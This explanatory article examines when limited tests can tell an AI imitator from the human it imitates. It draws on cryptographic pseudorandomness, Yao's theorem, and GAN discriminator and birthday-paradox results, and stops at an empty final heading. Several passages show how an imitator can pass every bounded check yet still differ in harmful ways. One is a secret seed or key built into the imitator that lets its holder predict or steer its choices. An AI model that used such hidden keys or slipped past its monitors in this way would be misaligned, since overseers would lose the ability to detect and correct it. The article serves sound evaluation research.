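# Imitators of human behavior that pass only computationally bounded tests

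## What does it mean that a test cannot tell an imitator from a person?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to do what a person did in the same situation. Developers first train a language model this way, by having it predict the next word in a very large body of human writing, and it can then produce new writing of the same kind. Engineers also train systems on other records of behavior, such as a driver's steering. The natural way to check how closely such a system matches the people it imitates is to look for a test that tells them apart. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

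Any judge, whether a person or a computer program, has limits. An imitator may pass every test in some limited collection and still differ from the person in ways that a stronger test would expose. Cryptographers worked out the theory of limited tests in the early 1980s, when they needed to define what an eavesdropper with ordinary computers could learn from a coded message. The same questions arose again three decades later with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces outputs, usually images, and a second tries to tell them from real ones.

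A guarantee that tests cannot tell an imitator from a person is useful because an imitator that acts as the person would should do no harm that the person would not do. Suppose an accountant never pays a client's money into her own account. If a system that imitates her did so, checking whether the money went to her account would be a test that tells the two apart. A guarantee protects against this theft, by ruling it out or at least limiting how often it happens, only if it covers that test. The harms a guarantee protects against therefore depend on which tests it covers.

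### Demonstrator, imitator and advantage

The demonstrator is the person or group of people whose behavior a system imitates. The imitator is the system trained to produce actions or text as the demonstrator would. Neither gives the same output every time, so each has a probability distribution over possible outputs. A distinguisher, or test, is a procedure that takes an output, with no information about its source, and returns 0 or 1.

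An office manager who gets requests to move a meeting can agree or refuse, either curtly or with an apology. She is usually curt when she agrees and usually apologizes when she refuses. Her imitator usually apologizes when it agrees and is usually curt when it refuses.

| Reply | Demonstrator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Yes, of course." | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "No." | 0.1 | 0.4 |
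| "No, I'm sorry." | 0.4 | 0.1 |

One test outputs 1 if the first word of the reply is "Yes". It outputs 1 on half of the manager's replies (0.4 + 0.1) and half of the imitator's (0.1 + 0.4), so it cannot tell them apart. A second test depends on the whole reply and outputs 1 if it is "Yes, of course." or "No." It outputs 1 with probability 0.8 on the imitator's replies and 0.2 on the manager's.

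The advantage of a test is the difference between those two chances, which is 0 for the first test and 0.6 for the second. If the difference is negative, swapping the test's 0s and 1s makes it positive, so only its size matters. If a fair coin decides whether the test is given one reply from the manager or one from the imitator, and we guess "imitator" whenever the test outputs 1, we are right with probability one half plus half the advantage. That is 80% for the second test and 50% for the first, which is no better than guessing at random.

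A test that checks only whether the reply is a single word would also fail to tell the imitator from the person, because both give one-word replies half the time. The imitator matches the person on how often each feature occurs and differs only in how often the features occur together.

Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that ordinary evaluations of language models for correctness, factuality or logical coherence are also tests in this sense, or distinguishers, since each one reads a limited stretch of text and checks it for a property that the training text has. Checking text for a property often takes much less computation than producing text that has it. For example, a short program can verify that a proposed set of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula, but nobody knows a fast general way to find such values.

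### The distance that a class of tests can see

Let F be a class of tests. The F-distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest advantage that any test in F achieves:

d_F(P, Q) = sup over T in F of | Pr[T(x) = 1 for x from P] − Pr[T(x) = 1 for x from Q] |

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound. It is used instead of the maximum when F is infinite and the advantages approach a value that no test reaches. In the office example, the class of tests that read only the first word gives an F-distance of 0. The class of all tests on the four replies has 16 members, one for each way of assigning a 0 or 1 to every reply, and gives an F-distance of 0.6.

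Adding tests to the class cannot lower the largest advantage, because every test in the smaller class is also in the larger one. A guarantee against one class therefore holds for every smaller class inside it, but may not hold for a larger class. Two different distributions can also have an F-distance of zero, as the first-word tests show. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017), which defines the F-distance in this form for GANs, notes that it is strictly a pseudometric for this reason, and that statisticians call it an integral probability metric.

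When F contains every possible test, the F-distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test can have. For a finite list of outputs, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities, here (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. The best test answers 1 on exactly those outputs that the imitator produces more often than the demonstrator, as the whole-reply test did.

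Total variation distance can be an unreasonably strict standard. If a clerk always pays an invoice with $100.00 and the imitator always pays $100.01, the distance is 1, the maximum, because a test for the exact amount always tells them apart. The Wasserstein distance is less strict. Its tests may return any number, not just 0 or 1, and it compares their average values. Its set of tests, F, contains every function whose value changes no faster than its input (the 1-Lipschitz functions). Such a function can differ by at most 0.01 between the two payments, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

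Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* why GAN researchers came to prefer this more forgiving measure. Stricter measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, require the generator to reproduce exactly the set of outputs that can occur, which is hopeless if real images lie on a thin, complicated surface among all possible arrays of pixels. The forgiving measure has an obvious weakness for actions, because getting one digit of an account number wrong may change the output only slightly but send a payment to the wrong account.

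Both classes are far too large to search. Chen and colleagues note that neural networks can approximate every Lipschitz function, but the size of the network needed may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Distinguishers that are trained neural networks are called discriminators, and real ones are far smaller than that. Arora and colleagues call the F-distance the "neural net distance" when F contains only networks with at most some number p of parameters. GAN training uses this distance or a close variant of it.

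### Ways to limit a class

Parameter count is one measure of size. Theorists often instead count the gates in a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of basic logical operations. Running time is a separate limit, because a small recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, can compute for a long time. Cao and Vempala use recurrent networks as tests, so they limit both the number of nodes and the number of update steps.

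The amount of output the test is given matters just as much. Suppose the whole-reply test from the office example is run on three independent replies from the same source, and the majority of its three answers is taken as the result. The chance of a 1 is then about 0.90 for the imitator and 0.10 for the manager, so the advantage rises from 0.6 to 0.79. Small gaps grow in the same way. A test that answers 1 on 50% of one source's outputs and 51% of the other's is almost useless on a single output, but over 40,000 outputs the expected number of ones is 20,000 for the first source and 20,400 for the second, with a standard deviation of only about 100. An imitator that passes when tested on one reply at a time may therefore fail badly when tested on a month of correspondence.

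For text, the result also depends on the length of the passage being tested. Cao and Vempala let a test read a document up to some position and then the next k tokens (words or pieces of words), which are either the document's own or the model's continuation of the same opening. They define the test's advantage as the gap between its results in the two cases, averaged over all positions in the document. A model is ε-indistinguishable from the training text if no test up to a given size has an advantage above ε. The choice of k matters because a crude model that picks each word based on the previous two can produce passable three-word sequences, but a test with a window of four or more words will easily catch it. The model also restarts from genuine text at every position, so the definition does not directly measure how the model behaves when it continues for thousands of words from its own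 earlier output.

The last limit on a test is its access to the imitator. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with either the real outcome or one drawn at random from the program's prediction, and has to tell the two kinds apart. At the lowest level, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample. At the third, it can query the program about patients of its own choosing, and at the fourth, it can read the code. The fourth level includes the other three, because a board with the code can run it on any patient.

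A test can have access to the code even when one of the two sources is a person, who has no code. In the definition of Dwork and colleagues, the test is given the program in both cases, and only the source of the outcome changes. In the case of imitation, a tester might have the imitator's weights, and study them for as long as its budget allows, while it tries to decide whether an action came from the imitator or from the demonstrator.

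### Every fast test, or every test up to a stated size

In cryptography the definition came from a practical demand. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted a code that reveals nothing about a message to an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the coded message. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the demand makes sense only for adversaries with limited computing power. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) model the eavesdropper as a circuit with a single output bit. The circuit receives the encryption method and a coded version of one of two messages. It distinguishes the messages if its probability of outputting 1 differs between them by more than 1/P(k), where P is a polynomial and k is a security parameter that sets the key length, among other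 things. The code is secure if no circuit of polynomial size can find two messages that such an eavesdropper distinguishes.

Yao (1982), in *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions (Extended Abstract)*, asked the same question about randomness. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) describes his test. A polynomial-time program that may toss coins reads a string and answers 0 or 1, and a set of strings passes if the program answers 1 about as often on them as on truly random strings. Pseudorandom generators stretch short random seeds into long strings that pass every such test.

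The general notion is computational indistinguishability. Two families of distributions, with one pair for each value of a parameter n, are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) explains the choice of time limits and of negligible advantage. The honest user's program should have a fixed, small polynomial bound, but the adversary's polynomial stays open to include as many feasible attacks as possible. Negligible is the right standard of rarity because a negligible event stays rare even after any feasible number of repetitions.

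An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how much error such a definition allows. Half of a population is certain to have some outcome, the other half is certain not to have it, and no efficient observer can tell which half anyone belongs to. A program that assigns everyone a probability of one half then passes every efficient test. A test that could sort people into the two halves would find that real outcomes always match the person's half and simulated ones match only half the time, which gives the test an advantage of 0.5.

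All of this is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows without limit. A developer has a single imitator, at a single n. An asymptotic guarantee would still hold if someone replaced the first million members of the family with anything at all, and the developer's imitator may be one of those. For example, an advantage of 2^(−n/1000) is asymptotically negligible, but at n = 1000 it is one half. The polynomial-time limit also doesn't exclude any test of a single system, because any one test on outputs of a fixed length takes some fixed number of steps, and some polynomial is large enough to allow it.

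A concrete guarantee instead states, for specific values of s and ε, that no test of size at most s has an advantage above ε. A full version also specifies the running time, the number of outputs and the kind of access. This is a claim about one imitator and one demonstrator, and a single test within the limits that does better than ε refutes it, whereas no finite experiment can refute an asymptotic claim. Asymptotic theorems are still useful because their proofs often contain an explicit recipe for working out a concrete bound, though that bound may be weak. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent up to polynomial factors and found that some are stronger than others once the actual resources are counted.

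Fixing ε gives up the protection against repetition that a negligible ε provides. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, F includes a test for that action, and ε is 0.001 for a single output. The imitator may then take the action with probability 0.001 on each output, which gives about a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a thousand outputs if the outputs are independent.

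## How can outputs pass every fast test and still be far from the original?

The test that read only the first word of the office manager's replies failed because it ignored the other words. A test that reads the whole output can also fail, because the calculation that would expose the imitator takes too long. Pseudorandom generators are the clearest example. They imitate a series of fair coin tosses, so we can calculate exactly how far their outputs are from the original.

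A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that takes a uniformly random seed of m bits and computes a longer string of d bits. Its outputs must pass for uniform d-bit strings, where all 2^d possibilities are equally likely, in every polynomial-time test, even one that runs much longer than the generator.

### Counting the strings

There are 2^m seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2^m of the 2^d possible strings. With 2-bit seeds and 4-bit outputs, for example, it can produce at most 4 strings out of 16. Take the test that answers 1 if a string is one of the generator's possible outputs. It answers 1 on everything the generator produces but on at most a quarter of uniform strings, so its advantage is at least 3/4. The same argument for any m and d gives

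total variation distance ≥ 1 − 2^(m−d)

With a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, the outputs cover at most a 2^−150 share of all 200-bit strings, or about 7 × 10^−46, so their distance from uniform is within that amount of the maximum, 1. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) make a similar point in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* about entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution in bits. Applying a function to a random input cannot increase its entropy, so these 200-bit outputs have at most 50 bits of entropy.

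The obvious way to carry out the test is to run the generator on all 2^50 seeds (about 1.1 × 10^15) and compare each result with the string. At a billion seeds per second, this takes one machine up to 13 days and a thousand machines less than 20 minutes. Trying every 128-bit seed would take a billion such machines about ten trillion years. Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* gives exhaustive search for the seed as its example of a test that would show the string isn't truly random but takes an unrealistic amount of time.

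A tester can also stop early. If it tries only 2^40 of the 2^50 seeds, which takes one machine about 18 minutes, it recognizes roughly one generator output in 1,024 and almost never accepts a uniform string, so its advantage is about 0.001. Each additional seed takes a known amount of computation and adds a known amount of advantage, which gives "stronger" a definite meaning.

Seed search only sets an upper limit on how hard a generator's outputs are to detect, and those of a badly designed generator can be much easier. Suppose each of the 200 output bits is the exclusive or (XOR) of some of the 50 seed bits, so the output bit is 1 when an odd number of those seed bits are 1. Linear algebra then gives at least 150 independent rules that hold for every output, such as "bits 3, 17 and 60 contain an even number of ones". A program can check all of them almost instantly, and a uniform string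 satisfies them all with probability at most 2^−150. The counting argument gives the same minimum distance from uniform for this generator as for any other with a 50-bit seed, but this one takes microseconds to detect instead of days.

Passing a set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a generator will pass another one. Håstad and colleagues cite linear congruential generators, which repeatedly multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a third. Their outputs pass a variety of standard statistical tests but fail a known polynomial-time test. Failure to detect a generator can also reflect the limits of the method used. For example, a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on outputs with m = 50 and d = 200 could not tell them from uniform strings.

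### Yao's theorem

Nobody can try every fast test, but Yao proved in 1982 that, for strings meant to look like coin tosses, it is enough to consider tests that try to predict each bit from the bits before it. On a uniformly random string, any such predictor is right exactly half the time.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If a program predicts some bit of the generator's output from the earlier bits with probability 1/2 + δ, we can turn it into a test that outputs 1 when the prediction is correct. This test has advantage δ.

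The other direction turns any successful test into a predictor. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, proves it with a hybrid argument, which moves from one distribution to the other in small steps. Suppose a test T answers 1 with probability ε higher on the generator's output than on uniform strings. Let H_i be a mixed string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. H_0 is then a uniform string and H_d is a full generator output. If p_i is the probability that T answers 1 on H_i, then

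ε = p_d − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_d − p_(d−1))

The d differences add up to ε, so at least one of them, say p_i − p_(i−1), is ε/d or more. The two mixed strings in this step differ only in bit i, which comes from the generator in one and from a coin in the other.

To predict bit i, a program takes the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output, guesses bit i by tossing a coin, and fills in the remaining bits with more coin tosses. It then runs T on the result. If T outputs 1, the program keeps its guess; otherwise it switches to the opposite bit.

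To see how often this works, let q be the probability that T answers 1 when bit i is wrong. A coin toss gives the right bit half the time, so p_(i−1) is the average of p_i and q. The program succeeds if its guess was right and T answered 1, or if its guess was wrong and T answered 0. Together these have probability

p_i/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p_i − p_(i−1)) ≥ 1/2 + ε/d

The predictor runs T once and tosses a few coins, so it is nearly as fast as T. But its edge over guessing may be smaller than T's advantage by a factor of d. For 200-bit outputs, a test with an advantage of 0.1 guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time. So to rule out every test with an advantage above 0.1 this way, we have to show that no predictor of about the same speed beats 50.05% at any position, or 50.00001% if the output has a million bits.

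Some of this loss is unavoidable because small errors in individual bits add up. If each of 200 independent bits is 1 with probability 0.51, no predictor can guess a bit correctly more than 51% of the time, yet a test that counts the ones can distinguish the bits from fair coin tosses with an advantage of about 0.11. The loss doesn't matter when the advantage is negligible, but for a single imitator with a fixed ε it can leave no guarantee at all. Yao's theorem also applies only to imitations of coin tosses, although Cao and Vempala prove a version for language models.

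Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses the same argument for tests that receive many outputs. The argument compares sequences in which the first i outputs come from the imitator and the rest from the demonstrator, so raising i by one changes a single output. If no test has an advantage above ε on a single output, then no test of about the same size has an advantage above sε on s independent outputs. With ε = 0.001, this bound is uninformative once s reaches 1,000, because an advantage can never exceed 1.

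Turning a many-output test into a single-output test is a problem when the demonstrator is a person, because the tester needs a supply of outputs from both sources to fill in the other places. Goldreich therefore assumes that fast programs can produce both distributions, and notes that this assumption is essential when the tests are themselves programs. It is unnecessary when the tests are circuits, because a circuit can have a fixed set of example outputs built into it. A guarantee about a person's behavior should therefore cover tests that come with recordings of that person.

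### What the existence of generators depends on

A small set of strings can pass for the full set, and this is easily provable. Suppose an imitator outputs a random entry from a list of 2^50 randomly chosen strings, each 200 bits long. The usual bounds on sampling error show that, almost certainly, no test whose program fits into three billion bits has an advantage above 0.001. Such a test is too short to contain the list, which is more than 10^17 bits long.

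The imitator would have to store the list too. A pseudorandom generator replaces the list with a short, fast program. But the seed search then becomes a short program as well, because it only has to run the generator on one seed after another. Limiting the length of the tests is therefore no longer enough, and their running time has to be limited too. Nobody has proved that a fast generator can pass every polynomial-time test.

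Cryptographers instead assume that one-way functions exist. A fast program can compute a one-way function, but given the function's value on a random input, any fast program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that value. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. Håstad and colleagues also list candidates based on coding theory and on the subset sum problem, which is to find numbers in a given set that add up to a target.

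Goldreich describes a simple way to build a generator when the one-way function f also rearranges the m-bit strings, so that each is the value of exactly one input. It uses a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no fast program can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The generator starts from the seed s and outputs

b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), …

When the output is read backwards, the next bit is always b(x) for some x, and anyone who knows f(x) can compute all the bits already read by applying f and b repeatedly. A program that predicted the next bit could therefore be used to guess b(x) from f(x), which we assumed to be impossible. By Yao's theorem, the reversed string passes every fast test. The original string does too, because a test can easily reverse a string first.

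Håstad and colleagues proved that a generator can be built from any one-way function, even one without this structure. Conversely, every generator gives a one-way function. If a fast program could recover seeds from outputs, a tester could run it on a string and check whether the seed it found produces that string. This check would succeed on the generator's outputs and almost never on uniform strings, provided the outputs are long enough compared with the seeds. So generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

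Checking a proposed seed is fast, so finding one is a problem in NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are fast to check is also fast to solve, so one-way functions and pseudorandom generators don't exist. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but that isn't known to imply that one-way functions exist. Goldreich notes that without one-way functions, no two fast programs could have outputs that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable, even if neither program imitates coin tosses.

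The general construction shows what is possible, but it would be impractical as a real generator. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* says it needs on the order of n^8 random input bits for a one-way function on n bits. Ignoring the constant factor, a 100-bit function would need a seed of 10^16 bits. *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, by Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, later gave a simpler construction with better parameters.

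No assumption is needed to fool sufficiently weak tests. For example, taking the XOR of every non-empty subset of 8 random seed bits gives 255 output bits. Any two of these are independent, so a test that reads only two has an advantage of exactly 0. A test that reads three can use the first seed bit, the second, and their XOR. These always contain an even number of ones, while three independent random bits do so only half the time, so the advantage is 0.5.

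### Pseudorandom choices in an imitator

Suppose an auditor tosses a coin for each of 200 invoices and checks the ones that come up heads. Her imitator does the same but gets its 200 heads and tails from a generator with a 50-bit seed. It can make at most 2^50 of her 2^200 possible selections, so their behavior is almost as far apart as possible. But if the generator is good, an observer who sees only the selections and cannot search on the scale of 2^50 seeds finds nothing unusual. The imitator checks as many invoices as she does on average, and it is no more lenient with any one supplier.

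Goldreich proves a general version of this. If a fast procedure uses pseudorandom bits in place of coin tosses, no fast program can find a situation in which a fast test would notice the change. If a program could, we could use it to distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings. We would run the procedure in that situation with a given string as its coin tosses, then apply the test to the result. Situations where the behavior differs may still exist, but they are hard to find.

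The proof works only if the procedure is fast, because the test for the generator has to run it. To apply the proof to a person, we must assume that a fast program could reproduce everything she does once her random choices are fixed. A trained imitator will also differ from her in ways the theorem does not cover.

Replacing the coin flips with the generator's output is normally harmless if someone picks the seed at random, uses it once and deletes it. A supplier who adds five fake invoices to the pile has a 1 in 32 chance that the original auditor checks none of them. The chance must be nearly the same with the imitator. Otherwise, a fast test could distinguish the generator's output from real coin flips by placing the fakes as the supplier does and seeing whether they all get through. The same reasoning covers any harm caused by a fast process that doesn't use the seed, as long as a fast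 test can recognize the harm.

An imitator can cause harm through a property of its behavior as a whole that tests on a small part of it will miss. Suppose a clerk gives every customer a different 64-bit reference number in no apparent order, and her imitator computes the numbers with a pseudorandom function, whose values fast tests can't distinguish from independent random numbers. Two customers can then get the same number. A test that asks for a few million numbers will almost certainly find no repeats, but among four billion customers the chance of at least one is about 40%. In *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023) treat such properties as a separate requirement, "truthfulness". They show how a developer can build one into a model directly, in a case where a bounded test could not enforce it because checking it exactly would require reading exponentially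 many values.

But if the supplier knows the seed, he can run the generator once, see which invoices the imitator will skip, and put his five fakes among them. The selections have exactly the same distribution as when nobody knew the seed, so no test of the selections alone can reveal the leak, however much computing power it has. A test that also used a list of the fake invoices would show that the imitator misses all five practically every time, instead of 1 time in 32, but the audit is meant to produce that list.

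With a seed this short, a supplier with enough computing power doesn't need inside knowledge. Once he has seen the imitator's first 80 decisions, he can try all 2^50 seeds. If the generator is good, probably only one will fit, and he can use it to predict the other 120 decisions. With a 128-bit seed the search would take too long, and he would have to get the seed some other way.

Cryptographers send secret messages by using this difference between people who know the seed and people who don't. In Kalai's example, the sender seeds the generator with a secret key and XORs each bit of the message with a bit of the generator's output. The result looks like random noise to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power, but the recipient can run the generator with the key and recover the message. If an imitator had a secret key built into it, whoever held the key could have the same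 kind of access to its apparently random choices.

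## What do discriminators of limited size miss in generative adversarial networks?

Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators so that fast tests cannot tell their output from random bits. Training can give the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) a similar property, because each round changes it to make a particular test, the discriminator, less successful. How closely its outputs resemble real data depends on the discriminators used in training.

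### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G is a neural network that turns random numbers z into an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

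V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images and the second is over random z. D raises V by giving real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. Since D and the generator are both neural networks, the training program can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would affect D's output, and adjust the parameters accordingly.

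Suppose D could be any function at all. We can then choose the best value of D(x) for each output separately. If x has probability a in the real distribution and b in the generated one, it contributes a log D(x) + b log(1 − D(x)) to V, which is largest when D(x) = a/(a + b). For the office manager's "Yes.", this is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Substituting the best values for every output gives

V = −log 4 + 2 JS(real, generated)

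JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from an equal mixture of the two. It is 0 only if they are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), if they have no outputs in common. In the office example it is about 0.19. So against an unlimited discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when the generator matches the real distribution exactly.

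Now suppose D can use only the first word of the reply, and the manager and her imitator can't be distinguished by that word. The best D then returns 1/2 for every reply, and V is −log 4, the same value a perfect generator would get.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to the real distribution, but under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. It also adjusts the generated distribution directly, while real training can adjust only a network's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that fully training the discriminator at each step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, and in their experiments they alternated single steps for the two networks. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, add that the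 analysis doesn't establish how much capacity or how many training examples are needed.

### How a stored sample passes

Arora and colleagues studied the case where both the discriminator and the data are limited. They start with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical draw has length close to 1. Suppose an imitator stores m draws from this distribution and outputs one of them at random. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the imitator and the Gaussian is then log 2, however large m is, because a test that stores the same m draws can accept every output of the imitator and almost no new draws from the Gaussian.

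The Wasserstein distance is also large, at least 1.1, unless m grows exponentially with d. In high dimensions, two independent draws are almost always about 1.4 apart. With d = 1,000 and a million stored draws, the chance that a new draw is within 1.2 of any of them is less than 1 in 10,000. The distance from an output to the nearest stored draw changes no faster than the output does, so it is one of the tests that the Wasserstein distance allows. This distance is 0 for everything the imitator produces and above 1.2 for nearly every new draw.

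These two measures detect the stored sample, but they are poor guides for training because developers have only samples of the real distribution. An imitator that memorized the training examples has a measured distance of about 0 from them. A perfect imitator produces new draws, which are far from every training example, so its measured Wasserstein distance is still above 1.1.

The neural net distance, which allows only discriminators with p parameters, doesn't have this problem. Arora and colleagues prove that with somewhat more than p/ε² samples from each distribution, the measured distance is almost certainly within ε of the true one. The proof is easiest to follow when the discriminators return values between 0 and 1 and the distance compares their average values.

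Take a single discriminator. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, its average over m draws differs from its true average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/8). The class contains infinitely many discriminators, but we can choose a finite grid of them that comes close to all the others. Suppose the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1, and moving them by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Then (17L/ε)^p grid points are enough for every discriminator to be within a distance of ε/(8L) from one of them. The probability that at least one grid point has an error above ε/4 is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

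(17L/ε)^p × 2e^(−mε²/8)

This becomes tiny once m is somewhat larger than (8p/ε²) log(17L/ε). Any other discriminator differs from its nearest grid point by at most ε/8 on each input. This difference can add up to ε/8 to the error through the true average and another ε/8 through the sample average, so the total error is at most ε/2. The same bound holds for samples from the other distribution, so the error in the distance between the two is at most ε. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but it affects m only through its logarithm.

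The calculation also shows what these discriminators miss. If m draws are enough to represent a distribution to every discriminator in the class, then an imitator that only repeats those m draws passes all their tests. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and the logarithm, this takes

p/ε² = 10^6 / 0.01 = 10^8 outputs

The constants and logarithm in the derivation would multiply this by roughly 100, but the result would still be tiny compared with the variety of real images. A hundred independent yes-or-no features, such as glasses or a beard, give about 10^30 combinations. A list of random strings passed every short test in the same way, because the tests were too short to contain the list.

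More training data does not help, because even unlimited data could only let training find the best discriminator with p parameters, whose advantage is still at most ε. Comparing the generator's outputs with the training set may not help either, because the list can consist of realistic images that aren't in the training set.

If the list is a random sample of a person's behavior, the imitator produces outputs that are harmful on their own about as often as she does. The danger comes from having so few different outputs. Suppose a help-desk worker makes up a new password for every caller, and her imitator picks from a list of 10^8 passwords she might have made up. Each password looks fine, but an attacker who gets the list can break into any of the accounts with at most 10^8 guesses.

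None of this proves that training will produce such an imitator. Arora and colleagues construct one by combining about p/ε² small generators, each of which produces practically a single output. The combined network needs on the order of p²/ε² parameters, or 10^14 in the example, but cryptographic generators can pass bounded tests with far less storage.

### Tests on many outputs

It is much easier to detect a short list from many outputs than from one. If an imitator has N equally likely outputs, the probability of at least one repeat among M of them is about

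1 − e^(−M²/(2N))

This is the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 share a birthday about half the time. With N = 10^8, the probability of a repeat is about 50% for 11,800 outputs and 99% for 30,000. A source with 10^30 equally likely outputs would almost never produce a repeat in samples of either size. A short program that looks for repeats can therefore detect an imitator that a network with a million parameters cannot reliably detect from a single output.

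While repeats are still rare, doubling the number of outputs makes a repeat about four times as likely. This fits the hybrid argument, whose single-output tests store the other s − 1 outputs. Such a test recognizes the imitator's next output with probability about s/N, so the argument's limit, s times the test's advantage, grows as s²/N.

The advantage of any test, whatever its size, is also limited. If the total variation distance for a single output is τ, the advantage on s independent outputs is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^s. This is because we can generate the two sources' outputs in pairs, each identical with probability 1 − τ. All s pairs are then identical with probability (1 − τ)^s, and when they are, no test can tell the sources apart. With τ = 0.01, the limit is about 10% for 10 outputs and 63% for 100. For the list of stored images, τ is already close to 1, so the limit is close to 1 even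 for one output. Looking for repeats exposes this existing difference without needing a copy of the list.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used the birthday paradox to test image generators, and *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang) presented the test again. Because two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, a program picks the 20 most similar pairs from a batch and a person checks them for near-duplicates. If batches of size s contain duplicates about half the time, the generator can probably produce around s² distinct images.

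The table gives some of the results. DCGAN is a GAN made of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and MIX+DCGAN combines three DCGANs. ALI also trains a network to infer the generator's random input from an image. Stacked GAN generates images from ten categories, and Arora and Zhang tested each category separately.

| Generator | Images | Batch size for duplicates at least half the time | Estimated number of distinct images |
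|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Airplanes | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 |

Squaring the batch size gives only a rough estimate. Solving the birthday formula for a 50% chance of a duplicate gives about 115,000 faces for DCGAN and 720,000 for ALI. By either estimate, DCGAN produced fewer distinct faces than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. The training images most similar to the duplicates were clearly different from them, so DCGAN had not simply memorized its training set.

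Duplicates can also appear when a generator produces a few images far too often. If one image has a probability of 10%, it will appear at least twice in a batch of 20 about 61% of the time, however varied the other images are. Arora and Zhang point out that this would also be a failure of the generator. The test did not work for variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because the faces they produced were too blurry for a person to say whether two were the same.

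*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaces the human judge with a face-recognition program. The paper estimates that its generator produces about 60,000 distinct faces after training on 20,000. That is three times the size of the training set, compared with five times for ALI, and far fewer faces in total than ALI produces. The comparison is rough, because a face-recognition program may count two different pictures of the same person as duplicates.

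Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes and found that the number of distinct images the generator produced grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before leveling off. This matches the theory, in which the length of a list that can pass is roughly proportional to p. But they tried only one simple design and described the experiment as a crude first test.

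A discriminator can also examine several outputs at once during training, as *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) proposed. This discriminator, which needs only a larger input layer, receives m images together, either all real or all generated, and gives a single answer for the whole group.

To see why this helps, suppose ten kinds of image are equally common in reality. One generator never produces two of them and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, but five have probability 0.14 each and five have probability 0.06 each. The best possible test on a single image has an advantage of 0.2 against either generator. With two images, its advantage is 0.36 against the first generator but only 0.24 against the second, and with three it is 0.49 against 0.28. Joint tests therefore penalize missing kinds of output, known as mode collapse, more than uneven frequencies.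 In an experiment with 25 separate clusters of points, Lin and colleagues found that the generator covered all 25 when the discriminator judged only two points at a time.

### Larger discriminators need more data

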